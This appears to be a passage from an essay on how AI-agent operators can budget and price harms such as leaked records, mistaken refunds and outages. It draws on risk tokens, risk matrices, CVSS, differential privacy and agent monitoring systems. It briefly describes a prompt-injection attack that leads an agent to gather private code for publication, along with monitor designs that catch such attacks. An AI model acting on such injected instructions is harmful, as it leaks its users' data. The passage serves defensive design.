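Public argument ends in decisions with costs, which is a difficulty for Anderson. Citizens who debate a road safety standard must still decide whether to spend another $10 million on barriers or on a clinic, although she has good reasons for objecting to how economists inform that choice.

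In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), Ruth Chang points out that two things can be comparable without sharing a unit of measurement. We only need some respect in which to compare them, which she calls a covering value. For example, nobody can measure creativity in units, but Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless painter.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang builds on that case with a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the talentless one up to Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the first. Chang argues that one small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They aren't equal either, because a slightly better Michelangelo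 still wouldn't seem more creative than Mozart. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and says that the two are "on a par". Critics suspect that the argument has the same flaw as the old proof that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed, since both rely on many steps that each look harmless.

The part of Chang's view that is useful for a budget survives that criticism. The retailer can be sure, without an exchange rate, that a mistaken $1 refund is less bad than sending a customer's medical purchases to her employer. As the refund grows, there will be a wide range of amounts for which neither mistake is clearly worse. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that people in such a position can commit themselves to one option, and that the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. A company might set a limit in that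 spirit, as a decision about what it stands for, but it couldn't defend the number as a measurement.

### What people think of those who do the sum

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to such comparisons in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator's decision. In one version, he could save only one of two sick boys. In the other, he could save one boy or save the hospital $1 million, which it could spend on other needs. Tetlock calls the first a tragic trade-off, because it sets two sacred values against each other, and the second a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money.

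The experimenters also varied how long the administrator took to decide. Participants thought better of him for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money. They did so even if he chose the boy in the end, because they felt he shouldn't have needed to think about it.

The experiment doesn't show that the participants were right. A hospital can use $1 million to save other patients, so administrators who refused to think about money would let more people die. When the money would be used that way, the choice is a tragic one between some patients' lives and others'.

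Still, the reaction has practical effects. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, W. Kip Viscusi (2000) gave mock jurors cases about a carmaker that had sold a dangerously defective car. They tended to punish the company for weighing the cost of a repair against the lives it would save, even when the company used a higher value for each life. Jurors could react similarly to a retailer that writes "one leaked address = $160" in its agent's settings if the file came out in court. That gives companies a reason to keep their prices vague, which makes the prices harder for anyone else to check.

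### Whether refusing a price sets one anyway

Defenders of a single currency reply that anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a harm has already put a price on it, and should state that price openly. By that reasoning, a retailer that skips the $45 review of its mass email is acting as if sending the wrong file would cost less than $4,500.

Pricing lives inconsistently can lead to avoidable deaths. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) reports what American programmes spent for each year of life they saved. The median was $19,000 for medical treatment and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. A year later, Tengs and Graham estimated that moving money between programmes could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year for the same total spending, which anyone who objects to putting a price on life has to address.

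That is a strong argument for checking one's decisions against each other, but a weaker one for the claim that every decision contains a price. The skipped review gives at most an upper bound on what the manager thinks avoiding a leak is worth, and only if she knew about the 1% chance of a mistake, believed it, and weighed only the money and the mistake. Perhaps she had no reviewer free that day. Next week she may pay for a review when less is at stake, because a regulation requires it. An observer who divides dollars by harms in both cases will get two different answers and learn very little about how she values avoiding a leak.

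### "Or" in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

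Dividing one threshold by the other gives

$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person.

Reading this figure as California's price for a life doesn't fit the rest of the definition, although the figure is fairly close to the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million.

The same division gives $20 million for a serious injury, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. The Department of Transportation values an injury it grades as "serious" at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million. At that rate, 51 such injuries come to about $71 million, far short of $1 billion. If SB 53 contained an exchange rate, it would treat a death as no worse than a serious injury, which is implausible.

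An exchange rate would also let the two kinds of harm be added together. At $20 million a life, an incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would total $2 billion, twice the threshold. But the law joins its two tests with "or", so it checks each kind of harm separately, and this incident meets neither test.

Such rules are common, and people don't usually infer prices from them. A car warranty that lasts for three years or 36,000 miles sets two limits on the manufacturer's coverage, but it doesn't imply that a year is worth 12,000 miles. New York's legislature passed an AI bill in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion, and the same division gives $10 million per person. That lower figure is not good evidence that New Yorkers value a life half as much as Californians do.

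Under SB 53, either kind of harm, at the stated size, is enough to justify the same duties. That doesn't mean the two are equally bad, or that anyone should accept one to avoid the other. The retailer could similarly require its agent to pause after $500 of mistaken refunds or one disclosed record, without valuing a record at $500.

The implicit-price argument becomes somewhat stronger again when the retailer changes the rule. Suppose each pause costs $300 in staff time and, only to save that money, the retailer accepts the risk of a second disclosure by letting the agent continue until it has disclosed two records. If the retailer knows how likely the second disclosure is, it can calculate the highest dollar value it could have placed on preventing it, and ask whether it would be willing to tell the customer that figure.

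## Risk tokens and severity scores as currencies

An operator that won't put a dollar value on a leaked address can charge its agent points instead. Computer scientists had this idea long before AI agents existed, to control what people could see. *MarketNet* (Yemini, Dailianas and colleagues, 2000) described a currency that users would spend on access to a computer system's resources. In 2004, a panel of American scientists proposed a currency for access to military secrets.

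### JASON's token

JASON is a panel that advises the US government on science and national security. Its 2004 report for the Defense Department found that the rules for classified information were so rigid that people worked around them. The military treated pictures from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified, and staff classified documents too low so they could carry them between meetings, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004).

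JASON wanted the government to decide first how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year. The numbers had to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Officials should then share information more widely until risk had "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". Google's engineers similarly treat an unused error budget as caution that gains nothing.

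JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. In its example, one token was the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, on a screen only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. For instance, a paper copy is riskier than a single viewing on a secure screen, a difference The Washington Times (2004) described as "hard" versus "soft" access. Employees would get new tokens perhaps once a year and would have to ask a manager if they needed more.

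*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes three phases in JASON's plan. The organisation would measure the risk of each kind of access, then limit the risk to any one document, and finally cap the expected harm from all access together, which is a consequence budget for people.

JASON defined the token by an event, so the risk of another action, such as handing over a paper copy, can in principle be expressed as a number of those events. But JASON gave no method for calculating that number. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, called JASON's scheme closer to barter and tried to supply a method.

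### A line of risk credit

Cheng and colleagues, at IBM and the US Department of Defense, started from multi-level security, in which documents and people have levels and people may read only documents at or below their own. They replaced this yes-or-no rule with the expected loss from a leak.

In their example settings, damage rises tenfold with each level, so a level 5 document is worth 10⁵, or 100,000 units. The probability of a deliberate leak depends on a "temptation index":

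temptation = 10^(document's level − reader's level) ÷ (11 − document's level).

An S-shaped curve turns the index into a probability. There is a separate probability of careless disclosure, which is zero for a reader with a strong enough need for the information. Each user has a line of risk credit, like the limit on a credit card. Access below a "soft boundary" is free, the system refuses access above a "hard boundary", and in between it charges the user for the excess over the soft boundary. Suppose an organisation puts the boundaries at 10,000 and 50,000 units. For a level 5 document that the reader needs, the results are:

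| Reader's level | Temptation | Probability of a leak | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Free |
| 4 | 1.7 | 20.9% | 20,900 | Charge of 10,900 |
| 3 | 16.7 | Almost 100% | Almost 100,000 | Refused |

Nobody measured these probabilities. Taken literally, the table implies that a fully cleared reader would leak one in every 18 such documents, and the curve never falls below 4.7%, even for the most trusted reader and the least sensitive document. Cheng and colleagues accept that the numbers are guesses, but argue that a conventional rule is also a guess, since it assumes a cleared person will never leak anything, and that it is better to guess openly. They also left the unit of damage to whoever writes the organisation's policy.

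A more serious problem with the free zone is that the system charges a level 5 reader nothing for the first document or the thousandth, although by the scheme's own arithmetic a thousand documents carry 5.6 million units of risk. Cheng and colleagues write that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of everyone's credit, but that is true only if the system charges for every access in full. Their prototype, part of an IBM data-analysis system called System S, did so. A user stated the most risk they would take on a query, and the prototype deducted the whole risk of the chosen search from their budget.

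They also wanted people to use risk well. Managers would compare each employee's results with the risk used, and adjust that employee's credit and rewards. Alternatively, employees could trade units of risk in an internal market, so that someone with a promising lead could buy them from colleagues who didn't need them. Molloy and colleagues simulated such a market and found that it produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than allocation by managers did. Their model assumes self-interested employees and harms that someone can estimate reasonably well. An AI agent has no salary to increase and, as Parkinson and colleagues put it, no fear of an audit, so only the hard limit carries over reliably to agents.

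In response to the objection that nobody can measure such risks, Molloy and colleagues said that the limit holds even when the measurements are wrong. That is true of the limit on tokens, but if an access charged at one token does ten times the assumed harm, the organisation can suffer ten times the harm it meant to allow.

### Why few organisations used them

Researchers continued to work on the idea. *Budget-aware role based access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) gave users a limited budget to spend on permissions. In 2017, IBM received a patent for *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, whose inventors included several of Cheng's co-authors. But *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which revives this work for AI agents, reports that few organisations adopted the idea and that most of the research remained theoretical.

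No one seems to have studied why, and the people who made the proposals explain it differently. Du and colleagues suggest that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear punishment. Salim and colleagues worried about the burden of constant budget decisions and about users spending everything before the budget expired. They also found it hard to put a cost on every task.

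*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an American defence paper written no later than 2009, predicted that a similar scheme would not be in full use before 2016. The system would need live information about every user and computer, and consistent risk calculations that nobody yet knew how to produce. It would also sometimes show secrets to people without a clearance, which the paper expected officials to call illegal. J. William Leonard, the head of the government's secrecy oversight office, broadly agreed with JASON's criticism, but told The Washington Times that rule changes after September 2001 had already made it easier to share secrets in an emergency.

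Agents remove some of these obstacles. Software can read a price before every action without tiring, and an agent won't rush to spend its budget before a deadline unless someone gives it a reason. But setting the price of each task is as hard as it was in 2013.

### Ranks and quantities

Most scores for agents' actions are simpler than Cheng's, and a designer can write them down in an afternoon, such as 1 for a minor harm and 4 for a severe one. The type of scale determines whether a ledger can meaningfully add these scores.

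The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, numbers show only the order. His example is mineral hardness, where diamond is 10 and corundum is 9 even though diamond is several times as hard. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On a ratio scale, such as length or money, zero means none of the thing and twice the number means twice as much. Sums and averages make sense on a ratio scale, but on an ordinal scale they depend on the arbitrary choice of numbers.

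Suppose the retailer ranks four mistakes its agent could make. A wrongly issued $10 coupon is 1, a wrong $100 refund is 2, an order history sent to a stranger is 3, and a file of customers' orders sent to a mailing list is 4. To check the ranks, suppose the last two would cost $5,000 and $500,000.

| What the agent does | Sum of ranks | Average | Maximum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five coupons | 5 | 1 | 1 | $50 |
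| One refund | 2 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| One customer file | 4 | 4 | 4 | $500,000 |
| One customer file and nine coupons | 13 | 1.3 | 4 | $500,090 |
| 200 order histories | 600 | 3 | 3 | $1,000,000 |

Adding up the scores makes five coupons worse than leaking the file. Averaging them makes leaking the file along with nine coupons less bad than a single wrong refund, so an agent could improve its score by making extra small mistakes. Taking the maximum gets both comparisons right, and would do so with any scores that kept the same order. But it rates the single file as worse than 200 order histories, because it ignores how many times something happens.

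Stevens admitted that averaging ranks often gives useful results. It works when the ranks are roughly evenly spaced, but the harms an agent can do are not. The steps between the retailer's four ranks are factors of 10, 50 and 100.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. Some number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. A $10 coupon issued wrongly every day would get 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while a $500,000 leak expected once in ten years would get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Both score 5, although the coupons cost $3,650 a year and the leak costs an average of $50,000 a year.

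Louis Anthony Cox analysed such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, mainly because many different risks share a rating.

It can also get the order backwards. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both counts is rated low, and one that is high on only one count is rated medium. Now suppose that the more severe hazards are less likely, so that

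probability = 0.75 − severity.

On this line, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a probability of 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 has a probability of 0.10 and an expected loss of 0.065, less than half as much, but the matrix rates it medium. Every low-rated hazard on the line has an expected loss of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated one has less. Picking hazards to fix at random would therefore work better than following the matrix, which is why Cox calls the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases.

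An agent's mistakes probably tend to follow this pattern, with frequent small errors and rare large ones. The same matrix would order hazards correctly if the more likely ones were also more severe.

Cox also shows that a matrix can't reliably flag rare disasters. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so each of its cells includes some hazards with almost no risk. If every hazard with the top rating must be riskier than every hazard with the lowest rating, no cell in that band can get the top rating, however severe its hazards are.

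A manager can reasonably use a risk matrix to decide what to discuss first, and use wide bands when the evidence is too poor for exact figures. People can notice errors in the ratings during that discussion, but they lose that chance when a ledger subtracts the ratings from a budget.

### What happened to the arithmetic in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams around the world use it to decide what to repair first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an analyst picks a category for each of several features, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the loss of confidential data would be high, low or none. Each category has a number, and a formula combines these numbers into two subscores, one for how easily someone can exploit the flaw and one for its impact.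 The final score is the sum of the two, rounded up.

Under that formula, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a little confidential data scores 5.3, and one that gives them complete control of the same system scores 9.8. A points budget would add such scores together, so two of the small leaks would count for 10.6, more than the complete takeover. FIRST never meant anyone to add scores for different flaws.

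In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued that CVSS should not add and multiply the numbers it assigns to its categories, because the categories are ordinal, and that nobody had justified the particular formula. They also objected that organisations use the score to measure risk, when it describes only the technical severity of a flaw.

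FIRST answers both points in its documents. It says that the score measures severity and that users should also consider their own circumstances. It also explains that experts sorted real flaws into severity groups, and that it chose the formula to approximate that order.

FIRST dropped the formula in 2023. For version 4.0, it divided about 15 million possible combinations of categories into 270 groups, had experts compare typical members of the groups, ranked the groups from least to most severe, and spread them over the scale from 0 to 10. This addresses much of the criticism, because the scores now rest on direct comparisons. It also makes clear that the scores are positions in an order, so they are no more suitable for adding than the old ones.

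Spring and colleagues proposed a method that uses no arithmetic. An analyst assessing a software flaw answers a few questions in turn, such as whether attackers are already using it, and the answers lead to an instruction such as "defer" or "immediate". A retailer could similarly sort its agent's actions into those that may go ahead and those that need approval. It would still need a separate limit on how many permitted actions the agent takes.

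### Scores for agents' actions

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for agents that work in finance. The system scores each tool call on five features, such as the permission the tool requires and whether the agent skipped a check it should have made, and takes the highest score as the call's risk. It then compares this risk with a score for the user's request and keeps the higher of the two.

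Taking the maximum requires only that the scores rank all risks in a single order. For example, a large payment scored at 0.40 has to be worse than a troubling fact about a customer scored at 0.30. The drawback is that several warning signs together count no more than the worst of them.

Jia and colleagues add the scores of the last five steps to capture evidence that builds up over several steps. In their example, a fraudster asks an agent to approve a suspicious invoice, and each of five steps scores 0.22. No single step looks alarming, but the total reaches 1.1 on the fifth, above the threshold of 1.0.

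This sum depends on the sizes of the scores, not only their order. Jia and colleagues set the scores by hand and say the numbers express an order. For the tool's permission level, that order is reading (0.10), recommending (0.30), writing (0.55) and overriding a control (0.80). If no other feature scores higher, two writes total 1.10 and cross the threshold, while an override and a read total 0.90 and don't. With scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.95, the order would be the same, but the two writes would total 0.90 and stay under the threshold, while the override and read would total 1.05 and cross it.

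The error does little harm here because crossing the threshold sends the step to a stronger language model for checking instead of blocking the agent. Other steps go to a cheaper model. In tests on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, the whole system reduced successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. Sending every step to the stronger model reduced successful attacks further, to 8.4%, but took 4.7 times as many calls to it. A rough total is good enough for deciding which steps to send to the more expensive model, but it would be a weaker basis for allowing an agent to make one more payment.

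Parkinson and colleagues use points as a real budget, but for access rather than harm. They suggest weights of 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer, deducted for every minute the agent holds the permission. They state that the weights don't estimate loss and that their absolute values are arbitrary. Cheng's tenfold steps would make the weights 1, 10 and 100. A budget of 90 points allows ten minutes of administrative access with the first set of weights and 54 seconds with the second.

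They add that their guarantees hold with any positive weights, the same defence that Molloy and colleagues gave. But they are more careful about what it covers, saying that the budget limits how much access an agent can hold, not the harm it does. An agent can disclose a file in seconds, before a per-minute charge has added up to much.

### What a point has to mean

Points can serve as the currency of a harm ledger only if a ten-point action is as bad as ten one-point actions. An action that cannot do harm must score zero, and a 1% chance of a 1,000-point harm must score ten.

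JASON's approach of starting from an event is a practical way to create a currency. The retailer could define one point as the harm of showing one customer's order history to one stranger. Its security officer would then estimate how many such disclosures would be as bad as each of the other mistakes. The retailer can check her answers against each other. If she says that a twelve-minute outage is as bad as four disclosures, and that losing a day's orders is as bad as 50 such outages, then losing the orders should be as bad as 200 disclosures. If she thinks it is closer to 20, her scores rank the mistakes but can't yet serve as a currency.

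A points budget also assumes that the harms of successive actions add up, but some don't, such as a leak that requires both a read and an email. Parkinson and colleagues address this by charging more points as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. In their example, the combination is having taken in untrusted text, having seen private data, and being able to send information out or change things outside. When an agent meets one of these conditions, each extra permission uses 1.5 times its normal number of points, and when it meets two, each uses three times the normal number. The system refuses the third condition no matter how many points the agent has. In their example attack, a malicious instruction leads an agent to collect private code in order to publish it. The refusal prevents the publication, while the budget only limits how much code the agent can read and for how long.

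If the retailer counts refunds and disclosures against the same points budget, it still sets a dollar price on disclosures. When a wrong $10 refund uses one point and a disclosed order history uses 500, anyone who sees the settings, including a jury, can work out that the retailer treats one disclosure as equal to $5,000 of wrong refunds. Points keep dollar amounts out of the settings file, but the retailer avoids the comparison only if it gives refunds a separate budget.

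## Separate budgets for separate kinds of harm

An operator can give each kind of harm its own limit, in its own native unit. The software then keeps one ledger per harm and refuses any action that would break any of the limits. If c_k is an action's charge for harm k and B_k is the limit on that harm, the next action may go ahead only if

c_k(1) + c_k(2) + … + c_k(n) + c_k(next) ≤ B_k for every k.

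Suppose the retailer's agent wants to send a courier the details of three customers whose parcels are missing.

| Harm | Daily limit | Used so far | Charge for this email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds | $500 | $40 | $0 | Fits |
| Records disclosed | 30 | 28 | 3 | Breaks the limit |
| Minutes of outage | 12 | 0 | 0 | Fits |
| Outsiders who get an unreviewed message | 100 | 61 | 1 | Fits |

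The software stops the email, even though the agent has $460 of refund money left. The last row limits the number of recipients as a proxy for harm to reputation, which has no unit of its own. A limit of 100 would stop a mistaken apology from going to 40,000 customers, although it doesn't measure how embarrassing the email would be.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, also set a separate limit on each resource an agent consumes. A contract might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external cost, and it ends when the agent uses up any one of them. They cite a team whose agents fell into a loop that ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

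In many risk scores, a good result on one harm can make up for a bad result on another. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring agents' actions, multiplies the risk on each dimension by a weight, adds the results and rescales the total to a 0–100 scale. With five equally weighted dimensions, an action with the highest possible risk to privacy and no other risk scores only 20. AURA also reports how concentrated the risk is, which would alert a person to such a case, but software that used only the total would not detect it.

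*Right-to-Act* (2026) calls a rule non-compensatory if passing other conditions can never make up for failing a required one. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, works out when a weighted score has this property. Suppose three checks each score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the software adds the scores. All three checks must pass if the threshold is 2.5, but two passes are enough if it is 2. In general, a failed check can be outweighed whenever the threshold is no higher than the sum of all the weights except the smallest. Besanson tried 264 settings of weights and threshold on every combination of verdicts from three checks. The worst setting let through 48 of the 98 combinations that a single check should have stopped.

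### Records weighted by sensitivity

A plain count of records treats a leaked delivery date like a leaked prescription. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a test of how agents with tools handle private data, gives each item a severity weight and calculates

leakage rate = weight of items wrongly disclosed ÷ weight of items the agent could have wrongly disclosed.

The rate is useful for comparing models, but a budget needs only the numerator, because keeping a thousand other addresses safe doesn't help a customer whose address has leaked. The retailer might give a delivery date a weight of 0.1, a name and address 1, and a list of medical purchases 10. With a limit of 30, the agent could then leak 30 names and addresses or three lists of medical purchases.

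The right weight can depend on who receives the data. *OCEAN* (2013), a study of personal information in open government databases, describes an earlier score in which the weight of each value varies with the context of the leak. Disclosing a customer's address to a courier does little harm, but disclosing it to a violent former partner could do a great deal. The weights are exchange rates so, as with points, ten items of weight 1 must be as bad as one item of weight 10. But they compare one loss of privacy with another, which is easier than comparing privacy with money.

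The retailer also has to decide whether to count repeated disclosures of the same record. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks among cooperating agents, counts each protected value once per run. Of 311 first-time disclosures in 970 runs, 188 came between the first and third turns, so a warning late in a task would miss most of them. It makes sense for a budget to count a record again when it reaches a new recipient, because one more stranger then knows its contents.

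Limits can also apply to each item separately. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a cloud model that plans an agent's work from a reduced description of private data, with a limit on how much it may learn about each object. Over 58 consecutive tasks, the system used up these limits. The average score for plan quality barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767, but on coding tasks it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because those tasks kept returning to the same objects. A limit per customer would probably have a similar effect at the retailer, protecting each customer from steady exposure, but the agent might have to stop helping the customer with the longest-running complaint.

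### Differential privacy

Statisticians and computer scientists already use a disclosure budget with an exact rule for addition. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. In the definition given by *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

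P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero. When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding a customer's record makes any result at most 11% more likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and to about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes ε values below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which an attacker already knows everyone else's data, so the actual leakage may be much smaller.

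Suppose a supplier asks the retailer's agent how many customers returned a certain heater. The software can answer with ε = 0.1 by adding random noise that shifts the true count by 10 customers on average. If the agent answers ten such questions, the ratios multiply to (e^0.1)¹⁰ = e¹, so the epsilons add up to 1. A limit of 1 would therefore allow ten answers.

An agent chooses its next question after seeing the last answer, so the rule has to hold when nobody knows the charges in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) studies this case. A privacy filter stops a series of questions before it exceeds a preset budget, while a privacy odometer tracks the loss without a preset limit. *DDUO* (2021), a tool that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, relies on simple addition, which stays valid when the program picks each ε as it goes. Other rules let the total grow more slowly than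 the sum, but they allow slightly less in that case. Refilling the budget is riskier than with an error budget because the supplier keeps the old answers, so a limit of 1 a month allows a total of 12 in a year.

Differential privacy protects people by adding noise, which doesn't suit most of what a customer-service agent writes. If the agent copies a customer's address into an email, it would almost never write that same email without her record, so no useful value of ε covers the disclosure. Adding noise to the address would protect her, but her parcel would then go to the wrong house.

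Free text also lacks clear boundaries between one person's data and another's. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that protecting everything a person has written doesn't protect what others have written about them. If a customer offers to take in a parcel because her neighbour is in hospital, her message contains the neighbour's private information. The choice of boundary also affects the strength of a guarantee, since the same ε gives weaker protection when it applies to each message than when it applies to each customer. NIST, the American standards institute, published guidelines for judging such guarantees in March 2025, partly because a lack of standards made vendors' claims hard to assess.

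*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger for free text. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document, and a large cloud model that can't see the document helps to write the answer. The cloud model receives the answer as it is written, so the answer can leak private information to it. For each token, the software measures how far the document shifts the probabilities from a reference based on the cloud model's own suggestions, and deducts that distance from a budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Once the budget runs out, the document no longer influences the answer.

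A random six-digit code contains ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of information. A budget of 4 nats limits the cloud provider's chance of guessing it to 34%, and reducing that chance to 0.1% would take 0.006 nats. When Yuan and colleagues planted such codes in documents and asked for them, the code appeared in 96% of answers when there was no limit and in none when the budget was 4 or 16 nats.

The budget greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems with private numbers. The small model solved 41% alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and no limit on disclosure. With a budget of 16 nats, the system solved 2%, because an average worked solution had used 72 nats when there was no limit. For this kind of task, a different design worked far better than a tight budget. The cloud model wrote a program without seeing the numbers, and the user's computer ran it on them. This design solved 69% of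 the problems and disclosed nothing.

Nats add up across answers, so the software can keep a running total for each document. But they measure how much information an answer contains, regardless of how sensitive it is. A yes-or-no answer about whether a customer has a certain disease contains at most 0.69 nats, one-twentieth as much as a random six-digit order number. A retailer that counted in nats would still need to weight the information by sensitivity.

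### The prices that separate limits imply

When the agent has more useful work than its separate limits allow, those limits imply a price for a record, even though nobody chose that price.

Suppose the limits are $200 and 30 records, and the agent has plenty of two kinds of task. Task A settles a claim for a damaged parcel. It is worth 10 to the retailer and uses $10 and one record. Task B traces a missing delivery. It is worth 12 and uses $5 and three records. If the agent does a tasks of the first kind and b of the second, the retailer wants to

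maximise 10a + 12b

subject to 10a + 5b ≤ 200 and a + 3b ≤ 30.

Doing only A gives 20 tasks worth 200 in total and leaves 10 records unused. Doing only B gives 10 tasks worth 120 in total and leaves $150 unused. The best mix is 18 of A and 4 of B, which uses up both limits and is worth 228.

The shadow price of a limit is the value gained by loosening it by one unit. With $25 more, the agent could replace one B with three As, for a total value of 246. The gain of 18 comes to 0.72 per dollar. With five more records, it could replace one A with two Bs, for a total of 242. The gain of 14 comes to 2.8 per record. Since

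2.8 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 3.89,

one more record is worth as much to the retailer as $3.89 more refund money.

The implied price changes with the record limit:

| Record limit | Best mix | Value | Shadow price of a dollar | Shadow price of a record | Implied price of a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 A | 150 | 0 | 10 | No finite price |
| 30 | 18 A and 4 B | 228 | 0.72 | 2.8 | $3.89 |
| 150 | 40 B | 480 | 2.4 | 0 | $0 |

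The implied price of a record stays at $3.89 for any record limit between 20 and 120, so a manager who thought that too low would not raise it by cutting the limit from 30 to 25. With a limit of 15 records, the money limit no longer binds. The agent has $50 left over, and no amount of extra refund money would make up for lowering the record limit by one. With a limit of 150, the record limit no longer binds, and one more record is worth nothing.

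The implied price also depends on the work available. If B were worth 15 instead of 12, the best mix would still be 18 and 4, but the implied price would rise to $6.67. The price is therefore a poor measure of how much the retailer cares about its customers' privacy. It does show which limit prevents the most useful work, which helps when someone asks to loosen a limit.

### What separation protects and what it costs

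Suppose the retailer merged its two limits into one dollar budget, at the implied price of $3.89 a record. That budget would be $200 + 30 × $3.89, or about $317. Each B would use about $16.67, so the agent could do 19. They would be worth 228, the same as the best mix under separate limits, but they would disclose 57 records, almost twice the old limit. Separate limits prevent the agent from disclosing more records when it spends less on refunds. This matters because the retailer keeps the unspent money, while the disclosures harm its customers.

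Separate budgets can also leave allowance unused, because the agent can't move it from one budget to another. In the 15-record case, $50 of refund money goes unspent while the agent turns away every missing-delivery claim. Each extra limit also gives the agent one more reason to stop and ask a person.

Separate limits can also miss harms that are bad only in combination. In one day, the retailer's agent could issue $490 of mistaken refunds, disclose 29 records, take the shop down for 11 minutes and send unreviewed messages to 99 people, and no limit would stop it. The "or" in California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap. Ye and Tan's monitoring software reports the highest share of any limit used. Here that would be 99%, about the same as if only the messages had gone wrong. Adding the shares gives about 385%, and the retailer could call in a person at, say, 250%. Adding them again puts the harms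 in a common currency, in which one record equals $16.67 of refunds. But a poor exchange rate does less damage in an alarm than in a budget, because the separate limits still hold.

Changing an action to fit one limit can make it exceed another. If the software replaced a $60 refund with a voucher from a partner company, it would save refund money but might have to send the partner the customer's record. Besanson therefore has the software check every limit again on the final version of an action. In his example, one step corrects a wrong price and another shrinks an order to fit separate budgets for money and carbon emissions. Which step ran first changed the result in 86 of 243 cases, so the operator has to set the sequence in advance.

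### Prohibitions first, then limits, then trade

Some designs put absolute rules ahead of any weighing. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that an AI system first discard options that break constraints such as privacy or legality, and only then weigh preferences among the rest. If no option survives, the system should decline or ask for more information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks such requirements in lexicographic order, so helping a user matters only among options that do equally well on every higher-ranked requirement, such as obeying an instruction to shut down.

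Strict priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain, as that paper acknowledges. Almost every email has some chance of disclosing something. If the agent always had to minimise that chance before considering anything else, it would never write to anyone.

Prohibitions work better when they name actions that software can recognise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that must verify a caller's identity before accessing an account and must pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. If the agent skips the identity check and the caller is the account holder, a ledger of actual harm would record no harm. The agent has still broken the rule, and the next caller may be an impostor.

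The retailer could forbid its agent to send card numbers or details of medical purchases to outsiders, even when the agent is within all its limits. Similarly, in *Agent libOS*, a budget restricts how much permitted work may run but never gives permission. Separate limits would cover refunds, other disclosures and outages. Within the record limit, the agent could use the sensitivity weights to choose between disclosing many delivery dates and a few addresses. A person would have to approve moving allowance from one limit to another.

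### Vector budgets and weighted objectives in agent designs

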